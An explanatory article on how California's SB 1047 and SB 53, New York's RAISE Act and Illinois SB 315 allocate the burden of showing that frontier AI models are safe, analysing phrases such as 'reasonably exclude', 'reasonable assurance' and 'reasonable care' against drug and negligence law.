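# Burden-of-proof language in frontier AI bills from California's SB 1047 onward

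## What it means for a law to make developers show that a model is safe

Frontier AI bills are proposals in American state legislatures to regulate companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The best-known early one is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. California enacted a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Congress had passed nothing comparable by then, so these state laws matter more than state laws usually do. WTOP News, in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states have roughly 20% of the country's population but about 40% of its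 AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

Each of these texts deals in some way with what a developer has to show about the safety of its model. This subject is often called "the burden of proof", but that phrase combines four questions that need separate answers: who must produce evidence, who must persuade, what level of care or safety the law requires, and when the matter comes up. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the bill's later wording, which required reasonable care, "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". That is a fair description of how much safety the bill demanded, but it can't be right about a lawsuit, where one side or the other has to prove its case.

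### Frontier models and the harms in question

Legislators identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, that is, to adjust their numerical parameters to fit large amounts of data. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's final committee hearing, SB 53 applies to foundation models (models with broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

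SB 1047 used the same figure of 10^26 operations. The version that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Compute is a stand-in for capability and is easier to measure than danger. A model above the threshold may turn out to be harmless, so the threshold determines only whether a developer has to address safety at all.

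The harms these bills cover are extreme. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 instead uses the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or a violent or property crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of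 its developer or user. Both bills exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere. Neither definition covers biased hiring software or ordinary privacy breaches.

The risk of rare, very large harms is hard to estimate from past events. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, told lawmakers and reporters that the danger was no longer theoretical and mentioned an attack on a municipal water utility in which the attackers used AI systems. Such an attack is a warning, but nobody could use it to calculate the chance of fifty deaths. A developer has to rely on tests, what it knows about its safeguards, and reasoning that connects the two to the world outside the laboratory. Here, "safety showing" means all the evidence and argument a developer produces to show that a model's risk of severe harm is acceptably low.

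### Producing evidence and persuading a decision-maker

The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a treatise on evidence in which the phrase covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, so doubt counts against the party with that burden.

Suppose a driver sues a car maker after a crash, claiming that the brakes were defective. If she offers no evidence about the brakes, the judge ends the case, and the car maker doesn't have to call any witnesses. If she brings an engineer who found a badly made brake line, she has probably met her burden of production. At that stage the judge considers only whether a rational jury could find for her, and draws every reasonable inference in her favour. The entry for *Burden of production* in Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996)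 gives the consequence of failing to meet the burden as dismissal or a directed verdict, a ruling that takes the decision away from the jury. Both sides usually carry burdens of production at some point in a suit.

The burden of persuasion is harder to meet. Suppose the car maker brings its own engineer, the two experts contradict each other, and the jurors cannot tell who is right. In an ordinary civil case, the driver then loses because she had to convince them that her account was more likely true than not.

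By contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show that the drug is safe. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, nobody may sell a new drug in interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness. The government must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if officials have too little information to decide. Officials don't have to find that the drug hurts anyone, so uncertainty counts against the company, whereas in the injured driver's case it would count against the driver.

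The drug statute also shows why it is useful to distinguish the two burdens. A company that skips adequate tests fails to meet the burden of production. A company that runs every reasonable test meets that burden, but it still fails to meet the burden of persuasion if the results are ambiguous.

Even lawyers use these terms loosely. The entry for *Burden of proof* in Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996) warns that people use the term for either duty alone, and sometimes for the standard of proof, which is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Examples of standards of proof are "more likely than not" and, in a criminal trial, "beyond reasonable doubt".

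The burden of persuasion could matter more than usual for frontier models, because inconclusive evidence is likely to be common. A developer's tests might find that a model gives some help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, while competent biologists disagree about whether that help makes any practical difference. A law built like the drug statute would keep the model off the market until the developer resolved the disagreement, whereas a law built like the brake case would let the developer release it and require a state that objected to show that it was unsafe.

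What it means to "show" safety also depends on whom the developer has to convince. A drug company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers use the company's data to decide whether a drug is safe and effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, as the FDA explains in *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The California bills gave frontier developers no equivalent reviewer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), said that the bill did not create a licensing regime. Even under the original February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the developer would first decide for itself whether it could rule out a hazardous capability. If so, it would send its grounds to a state office under penalty of perjury. Under such a bill,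 a developer "shows" safety by reaching a conclusion it can defend and keeping the evidence in case the state contests it.

SB 53 is even further from the drug model. A large frontier developer must publish an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. This comes close to a burden of production without a burden of persuasion, since the developer must produce material but no official has to find it convincing before the model is released.

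### The standard of conduct

A standard of conduct is the level of care or the result that a law requires. It is what someone has to prove or disprove, but it doesn't specify who.

Under negligence law, a car maker must take reasonable care, roughly the care a sensible manufacturer would have taken in the same position. A legislature could instead require every new car to stop within a fixed distance. A manufacturer that designed and tested its brakes conscientiously but still sold a car that stops too slowly has met the negligence standard and broken the stopping-distance rule. Either standard can be combined with either allocation of the burden of proof. A legislature could require the injured driver to prove carelessness or the manufacturer to prove care, and the words "reasonable care" would be identical in both statutes.

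Changing the wording from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" therefore changes what the parties would argue about, but does not by itself move the burden of persuasion from one to the other. thezvi's remark is mistaken on this point. Under reasonable care, a developer does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur, but someone would still have to prove in court that the developer had or had not been careful.

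Nearly all the key phrases in these bills use some form of the word "reasonable", but it describes different things. In "reasonably exclude" and "reasonable assurance" it describes how confident a developer must be in a conclusion. In "reasonable care" it describes the developer's effort, and in "unreasonable risk" it describes the danger that remains after that effort. A company that tests diligently and copies its competitors' best practice may still be able to rule out very little about its model, so it can meet a standard of effort without meeting one of confidence. The final SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care over their safeguards and also barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

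### When the question comes up

Before 1938, federal law did not require drug companies to prove their products safe, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. After more than 100 patients died from an elixir of sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent, Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before marketing a drug.

Under current drug law, the question of safety comes up at more than one stage. A company must send the government information about the drug and the design of its study, and may normally start testing in people 30 days later. It needs approval before it can sell the drug. To withdraw that approval later, officials have to give notice, offer a hearing and make their own findings, usually on new evidence. The company is therefore in a stronger position once the drug is on the market, but doubt about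 safety can still count against it, because one ground for withdrawal is new evidence that leaves the drug no longer "shown to be safe".

The question of whether a frontier model is safe can arise before training, before release or after harm, and what anyone can know differs at each stage. Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer can argue only from its plans, its security and the behaviour of earlier models. Before release, it can run tests, but these may miss what a determined user will get out of the model or what the model can do after someone modifies it. After a disaster, the argument is about what caused the harm and whether the developer was at fault.

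The final text of SB 1047 attached duties to all of these moments and to some in between:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and put in place a written safety and security protocol.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, install safeguards, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them.
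- Within 30 days after first release, it had to send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, and then a new one each year.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, it had to report the incident to the Attorney General.

The second set of duties applied before release and also before a developer used a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided them by keeping a model in-house for its own work.

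Under SB 1047, a developer could break a rule about training a model and owe no civil penalty for years, or ever. The civil penalty for breaching safety duties applied only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill did not write this condition into other remedies, such as a court order to stop.

SB 53 imposes its main duties later than SB 1047 would have. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, contrasts the law's deployment-stage obligations with the requirements SB 1047 would have imposed before training. A developer must now publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Some duties don't depend on release. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

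### The texts in order

SB 1047 reached the governor after passing the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act on the condition that legislators would adopt chapter amendments, the state's term for a follow-up law that changes a signed bill. Those amendments removed the original's ban on risky releases and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

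Illinois used the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and added yearly audits by independent third parties. Those audits begin in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. It does not require any developer to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains.

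| Date | Text | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | California SB 1047, as introduced | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| June 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly committee version | "reasonable assurance" |
| 28–29 August 2024 (veto: 29 September 2024) | SB 1047, as passed | "reasonable care" |
| June 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as passed | no "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
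| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53, as signed | publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, as signed | no "unreasonable risk of critical harm", pending amendment |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | publish a "frontier AI framework" |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315, as signed | "frontier AI framework" with annual independent audits |
| 9 September 2026 | California SB 813, as signed | voluntary "Independent Verification Organizations" |

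## SB 1047 as introduced: ruling out dangerous capabilities before training

The first version of SB 1047, dated 7 February 2024, came closer than any later version to making developers prove that their models were safe. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could make this finding, called a "positive safety determination", was exempt from most of the bill's duties. A developer that could not, or did not know, had to carry out all of them.

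Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill in milder terms in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said California had to ensure that the few companies building extremely powerful models "take reasonable care" to prevent serious harm, and it gave safety testing and cybersecurity as examples of basic precautions. The February text did not contain the words "reasonable care". To make the determination, a developer had to be confident of a result, and careful effort alone might not be enough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill.

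### What a developer had to rule out

A hazardous capability was the ability to enable an extreme harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The developer also had to rule out that the model "may come close" to having such a capability, after allowing for a "reasonable margin for safety". The bill gave no figure for this margin. If a model in testing could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen but failed at the last two, it would not have had the capability, yet its developer could hardly have ruled out that it came close.

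The developer also had to allow for later changes to the model, including further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a model's refusals when making the determination, though safeguards mattered elsewhere in the bill. A model that normally declined to explain how to make a nerve agent still had the capability if it would explain it once somebody had trained the refusals away.

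### The decision before training

At this point the model did not exist, so the developer had nothing to test. It had to reason from what it knew about similar models and "incorporate all covered guidance". Covered guidance meant industry best practices, relevant technical standards, and guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and from the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created inside California's Department of Technology.

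The bill offered a shortcut based on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A developer could make the determination if its planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive safety determination. The comparison model could also be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". A company planning a weaker model could therefore rely on the determination another company had made after training and testing a more powerful one.

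The shortcut offered little to the leading company, which would have no stronger cleared model to use for comparison. A model large enough for the bill to cover would also rarely do worse on every benchmark than a harmless one below the threshold. Benchmarks were also an imperfect guide to danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis quoted a statement in which Wiener explained that average performance rises predictably with computing power, while performance on any individual task is harder to predict. A planned model could trail a cleared one on general tests and still be better at one dangerous task. An amendment of 16 April added a requirement that the new model have no greater general capability than the model it was compared with. Neither version specified what would happen to a company that relied on another company's determination if that determination proved wrong.

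A developer that made the determination had to send the Frontier Model Division a certification under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its conclusion. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The certification put the developer's reasoning on record before training began, which would have made it harder to invent a better justification after something went wrong. The February text applied the penalty of perjury only to this first certification, and the April amendments extended it to certifications made after training and to annual reports.

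### What followed if the developer could not decide

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but before starting it had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and escape, including attempts by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- implement all the covered guidance;
- adopt a safety and security protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the critical harms they could cause, put senior staff in charge of it, and send the state a copy;
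- hold off from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The protocol had to specify in advance which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for the safety margin and for fine-tuning by outside experts, and include enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. This would have made it harder for a developer to run tests first and then declare the results good enough. The developer could still change the protocol if it sent the state the new version within 10 business days.

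After training, the developer had to test the model. If the results ruled out a hazardous capability, the developer had a second chance to make the determination and drop most of its remaining duties. It then had to send the state its methods, its results and the basis for its conclusion within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after releasing the model. Officials might therefore not see the evidence until the public was already using the model.

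If the results were bad or inconclusive, the duties continued. Before release, the developer had to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause a critical harm. Every year, the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance, describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm.

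Under the February text, the developer of a model with a positive determination still had to reevaluate its procedures periodically and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### When a determination was unreasonable

A developer could not escape its duties by relying on an "unreasonable" determination. The California Legislature's February text defined this as one in which the developer failed to account for reasonably foreseeable risks or testing weaknesses and reached the wrong conclusion as a result. A risk or weakness was reasonably foreseeable if another party had identified it by the time the developer released a model. That party could be another developer of a comparable model, the Frontier Model Division, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a federal body that worked on testing AI models), or an independent standards or testing organisation that the Division or the Institute had cited.

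Suppose a company tests its model only by typing questions into it and finds nothing alarming. Before the release, a rival discovers that a comparable model can design dangerous molecules when connected to chemistry software. The company ignores this, keeps its determination, and later learns that its own model can do the same. Its determination was unreasonable, so the company owed the state all the duties it thought it had avoided.

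Because the cut-off was at release, a company couldn't certify its model before training and then ignore new research. The rule also did not require another developer to have published its finding, so, read literally, a competitor's confidential test could make a risk "foreseeable" to a company that had never heard of it. However, if the list of outside sources was meant to be complete, a danger that nobody else had noticed could not make a determination unreasonable, even though the most advanced company would be the most likely to encounter such a danger first. The rule applied only to inaccurate determinations, so a careless one that happened to be correct did not violate it.

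Wiener softened the rule for good-faith errors. Under the 20 March version, a developer that made such an error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

### How heavy the burden was

Like the drug statute, the February bill made uncertainty count against the company. The extra duties applied unless the developer could rule out the danger, and the state did not have to show that a model was dangerous. Ambiguous test results would therefore have left those duties in place.

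A developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities, however, faced much milder consequences than a drug company, which cannot sell an unproven drug at all. The California Senate committee pointed out that SB 1047 did not prohibit training or widespread use merely because a developer had failed to make this determination. It thought most developers would probably be unable to make it before training, given how powerful these models were. Only the separate clauses on unreasonable risk could require a developer to stop.

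The developer also made the determination itself. The Frontier Model Division could review annual reports and advise the Attorney General, but it could not reject a determination. An Attorney General who disagreed with one had to sue, and a court could then impose a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The developer was therefore required to resolve doubts against itself, though it had a strong financial reason not to. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, objected to self-assessment in the related case of safety protocols. It told the committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the state or independent third parties.

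### Objections about untrained models

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill made frontier models impossible to build because it put developers in "a perpetual catch-22". The coalition said developers had to train a model to test it, but couldn't train it until they had made a determination that depended on those tests.

The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model after taking precautions. This reply is correct, and it refutes the claim that the bill banned frontier models. It does not answer the more modest complaint that the bill required a step the leading developers would nearly always fail. Wiener's own defence of the bill supports that complaint. He said that hazardous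 capabilities in the next generation of models could not be ruled out without testing, which suggests that developers of the largest models could realistically make a positive determination only at the second opportunity, after training.

Chamber of Progress, another trade group, made the argument more broadly, writing that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" and made them guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties who later used the model. The committee answered that many leading researchers and executives had publicly warned of severe risks from AI, including extinction. That is a good answer to the charge that the danger was imaginary, but it doesn't tell a developer when it has done enough to rule out dangerous capabilities. The word "reasonably" was supposed to set that limit, since it meant that a developer need not eliminate every remote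 possibility. But the committee observed that, although reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, its appearance in so many of the bill's definitions arguably made the text hard to interpret.

### Objections about open-weight models

The determination mattered most to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still watch for misuse and cut off customers if it can't rule out a hazardous capability, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the model. A positive determination was therefore an open-weight developer's best route to a lawful release, yet the bill required the developer to account for whatever others might do to the model afterwards.

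The California Chamber of Commerce's main objections were that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for later uses they could neither foresee nor block. The February definition of a full shutdown gave some grounds for worry, because it covered all copies and derivatives on machines controlled by "a person", without specifying which person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded in its June analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Its amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, and let developers build the capability into hardware instead of the model.

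This settled the complaint about shutdown but not the one about modification. As the bill stood in June, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. In the same analysis, the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. If those numbers are roughly right, a user could change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the data used to train it, and the developer would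 have had to anticipate the results.

### The limited duty exemption and its deletion

On 16 April 2024, Wiener amended the bill and replaced "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption". The April text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could skip the determination and accept the full set of duties. A developer seeking the exemption still had to show the same things as before. The new name was more accurate, because the state was not declaring any model safe. It also made clearer that the duties were the rule and that a developer had to justify an exception.

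The Senate passed the bill on 21 May with the "reasonably exclude" wording still in it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By 5 June, the exemption instead required "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. That version lasted about two weeks, until the Assembly committee proposed amendments for its 18 June hearing that removed the exemption.

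The committee gave two reasons in its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The first was that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and the committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument with approval. This is odd because the Senate committee had already rebutted the argument, which had since become weaker: the determination was now optional, so nobody had to make one before training. The committee also deleted the developer's second chance to make the determination, although the argument didn't apply to it because the developer would by then have a finished model to test.

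The second reason was that the whole bill rested on the assumption that models above the computing threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This does explain the full deletion, although the committee conceded elsewhere in the analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless". Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. A developer could no longer avoid the duties by producing evidence that its model was harmless, and would have to wait for the state to change the threshold. The trade associations' complaint that the exemption was impossible to get had led to its removal, so every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety protocol and carry out a risk assessment.

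## Reasonable assurance: what safety plans had to show until August 2024

Until August 2024, every version of SB 1047 required a developer's safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" of a safe result. At first, only developers without a positive safety determination needed a protocol, and the tests in it had to meet the "reasonably exclude" wording instead. By the end of June, reasonable assurance was the bill's main standard. The Assembly committee had deleted the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model needed a protocol, and "reasonable assurance" now applied to the tests as well as the protocol.

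### How the wording changed

Under the California Legislature's February text, a protocol could provide this assurance if a developer following it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or enable others to produce a derivative with one. A protocol could also qualify if its safeguards would prevent critical harms. A company that expected its model to be able to help design a pathogen could therefore still comply if its safeguards were good enough.

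The 5 June text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" in the clause on tests. It also added the first statement of what reasonable assurance did not mean. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *CA SB1047* (2024), lists these changes as "author's amendments", so they came from Wiener, not a committee.

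The old and new phrases are close in meaning, since both concern how confident a developer must be that a danger is absent. The word "reasonably" softened "exclude the possibility," which sounds stricter on its own. The clearest difference is that only the new phrase came with a definition.

Two weeks later, the committee's amendments changed the main focus of what the developer had to assess from hazardous capabilities to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The committee presented this as a simplification, but it also changed the substance of the assessment, because risk depends on who can use a model and what obstacles they face as well as on what the model can do. The amendments also removed the "reasonable margin for safety" and the requirement that a model not "come close" to a hazardous capability.

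| | 7 February 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 3 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What following the plan had to assure | No hazardous capability, or safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harms | No hazardous capability, or safeguards sufficient to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harms | No model or derivative from the developer that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| What the named test results had to do | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "provide reasonable assurance" that there is no hazardous capability | "provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk |
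| Safety margin | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Modified copies | Explain how testing includes fine-tuning by outside experts | The same, and address the model's use in modifying or creating other models | Explain how testing assesses the risks of modification, and address the model's use in modifying or creating other models |
| Replication | Enough detail for third parties | Enough detail for third parties | Enough detail for third parties |
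| Definition of "reasonable assurance" | None | Not "full certainty or practical certainty" | Not "full certainty or practical certainty" |

### What a developer had to put in the plan

The 3 July text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* still required developers to name specific tests before training, along with the results that would be sufficient. For example, a company worried that its next model could help novices make a pathogen might plan to set two groups of novices the same laboratory planning tasks, giving one group the model and the other only a search engine. It could specify that the result is good enough if independent biologists rate the two groups' plans about equally. The protocol would have to describe the tasks, participants and scoring well enough for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

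The plan also had to state its requirements objectively, so that the developer or a third party could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would not meet this standard. It would be much easier to check a promise not to release the model unless the two groups' scores differ by less than five points.

Now suppose the group with the model does slightly better, and the biologists disagree about whether the difference matters. The company has run its test, but the test has not produced the result the company named as sufficient. Within the plan, at least, doubt counted against the developer, so the company would have to improve its safeguards, run further tests or hold the model back unless the plan offered another way to reach reasonable assurance.

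The developer chose both the tests and the results that counted as passing. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which supported the bill, stressed that the developer did not have to wait for any agency's approval. A company could have picked an easy test. The main limit was the requirement that the named results be sufficient for reasonable assurance, so the meaning of that phrase determined how easy a company's tests could be.

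The bill also had separate clauses requiring a company to have an adequate protocol and to implement it as written. A company with a weak protocol would have breached the first even if it followed the protocol faithfully, and a company that skipped half the tests in an excellent protocol would have breached the second.

### Assurance before there was a model

Every developer had to have its protocol in place before training, when it had no model to test. The committee had deleted the exemption over what looks like the same problem, but the exemption had required a developer to be confident about a particular future model. The protocol instead had to provide reasonable assurance that *if the developer complied with it*, the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

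A plan could offer reasonable assurance without predicting the model's capabilities. It could require the company to pause training at set points, test the partly trained model, and stop if the results exceeded a danger threshold. The company would need to trust its tests and its willingness to stop, and earlier models could provide evidence about both.

This answers most of the California Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 objection, but it assumes that the tests work. If no available test could detect a model's dangerous ability, a rule requiring the company to stop after a bad result would not help. The word "produce" also created a difficulty, because a company that tested only after training might already have produced the dangerous model. The company could plausibly reply that a model locked in a secure facility posed no unreasonable risk, but the July text no longer had the separate route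 for dangerous models with sufficient safeguards.

### Modified copies

The requirements on modified copies became looser in one way and stricter in another. In February, the bill required the developer to explain how its testing included fine-tuning by outside experts who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities. By July, it required the developer to explain only how the tests assessed "the risks associated with post-training modifications". A company could have argued that an analysis of earlier models was enough and that it did not need to hire anyone to attack the new one.

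The developer now had to name test results that would provide reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original model. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned below the bill's threshold. The bill limited the cybersecurity and shutdown duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer", but it did not limit the testing clause in this way. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have needed evidence about copies it had no access to.

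By 5 June, the plan also had to address the possibility that someone might use the model to modify models or create new ones. The July text still described the concern as modifications that "may generate hazardous capabilities", although the committee had by then removed the list of harms that defined a hazardous capability. The term's meaning was still fairly clear without the list.

### What the definition ruled out

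The July definition of reasonable assurance was a single sentence: it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer therefore did not have to rule out every possibility of error, or even reach practical certainty, which usually means being sure enough that a sensible person would treat the matter as settled.

The July definition would have mattered in a dispute. Suppose ten expert teams try to get a model to help with a nerve agent and all of them fail, and the Attorney General points out that an eleventh might have succeeded. That might have been a serious objection if the bill had required practical certainty. Under the July definition, the mere possibility would not have been enough. The state would have needed a reason to think the ten attempts were a poor test of the model, such as that none of the teams had tried fine-tuning.

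However, the definition did not specify how confident a developer had to be in its conclusion, so it was unclear whether 70% was enough or 95% was needed. The developer needed *reasonable* assurance that there was no *unreasonable* risk, and the bill gave no number for either. Suppose a company estimates that releasing its model carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing mass casualties, but admits that the true figure could be one in a thousand. Unreasonable risk concerns whether a one-in-a-million chance is acceptable, while reasonable assurance concerns whether the company's evidence is good enough to rely on that estimate.

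The phrase already had an established meaning in financial auditing and nuclear licensing. Auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which American auditing standards treat as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants an operating licence, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court ever had to interpret the phrase in the bill. A California court would probably have started with the bill's own definition, and might then have looked to these fields to fill the gap it left. They would have supported requiring high confidence, but would have given the court little further guidance. Auditors work to detailed professional standards, and the nuclear regulator reviews the application itself,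 whereas SB 1047 had no settled tests for frontier models and no official who had to be satisfied before release.

### Whether developers had to guarantee safety

The California Chamber of Commerce came close to reading the standard as a guarantee. The Assembly committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quoted the Chamber's complaint that developers would face liability for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". The Chamber also called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". It used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in its catch-22 argument against the exemption, but did not explain why a developer could not provide reasonable assurance once it had a model to test.

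Committee staff disagreed, saying that the requirements were "not onerous" and that "basic risk assessments" were the bare minimum Californians should expect. They added that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Wiener's view of "reasonable assurance" is clearest from his June amendment, under which the phrase did not require full or practical certainty.

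Supporters did not always distinguish reasonable assurance from a guarantee. The campaign page described the duties as basic precautions, but it also said that developers had to conduct self-assessments "to ensure these outcomes will be prevented". Committee staff also wrote of "guaranteeing the safety" of a model when they raised doubts about fine-tuned copies, and critics could have quoted that analysis to argue that the bill demanded a guarantee.

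The words of the bill don't support that reading. Even setting the definition aside, the plan had to address only unreasonable risks of critical harm, not prevent every misuse. In the yearly certification, a senior officer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harms, which would make no sense if a compliant protocol had to guarantee safety. The officer signed under penalty of perjury, which may explain some of the Chamber's alarm about criminal liability, although honest mistakes are not perjury.

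The June text also listed factors for model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division was to propose and the state's Judicial Council could adopt or reject. The factors included how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had investigated risks carefully, "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art". A jury that considered these factors would have judged the company's work by what was achievable at the time, without requiring a guarantee.

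"Basic risk assessments" understates the requirement. A company can carry out an excellent risk assessment and still conclude that it does not know whether its model is dangerous, which gives it no assurance. The protocol had to identify results that would justify confidence, and developers' existing safety tests were not necessarily able to produce such results. The jury factors might have led courts to accept the best available methods as sufficient, but the protocol clause itself did not state that best efforts were enough.

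The difference mattered most for open-weight models. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer count on monitoring users or withdrawing access, so its confidence must rest largely on evidence about what strangers could do with the model. If nobody knows how to test for that reliably, the company cannot provide reasonable assurance however hard it tries. The critics' best argument was therefore that the science might not yet support the confidence the bill required. The disclaimer about certainty was only a partial answer to this.

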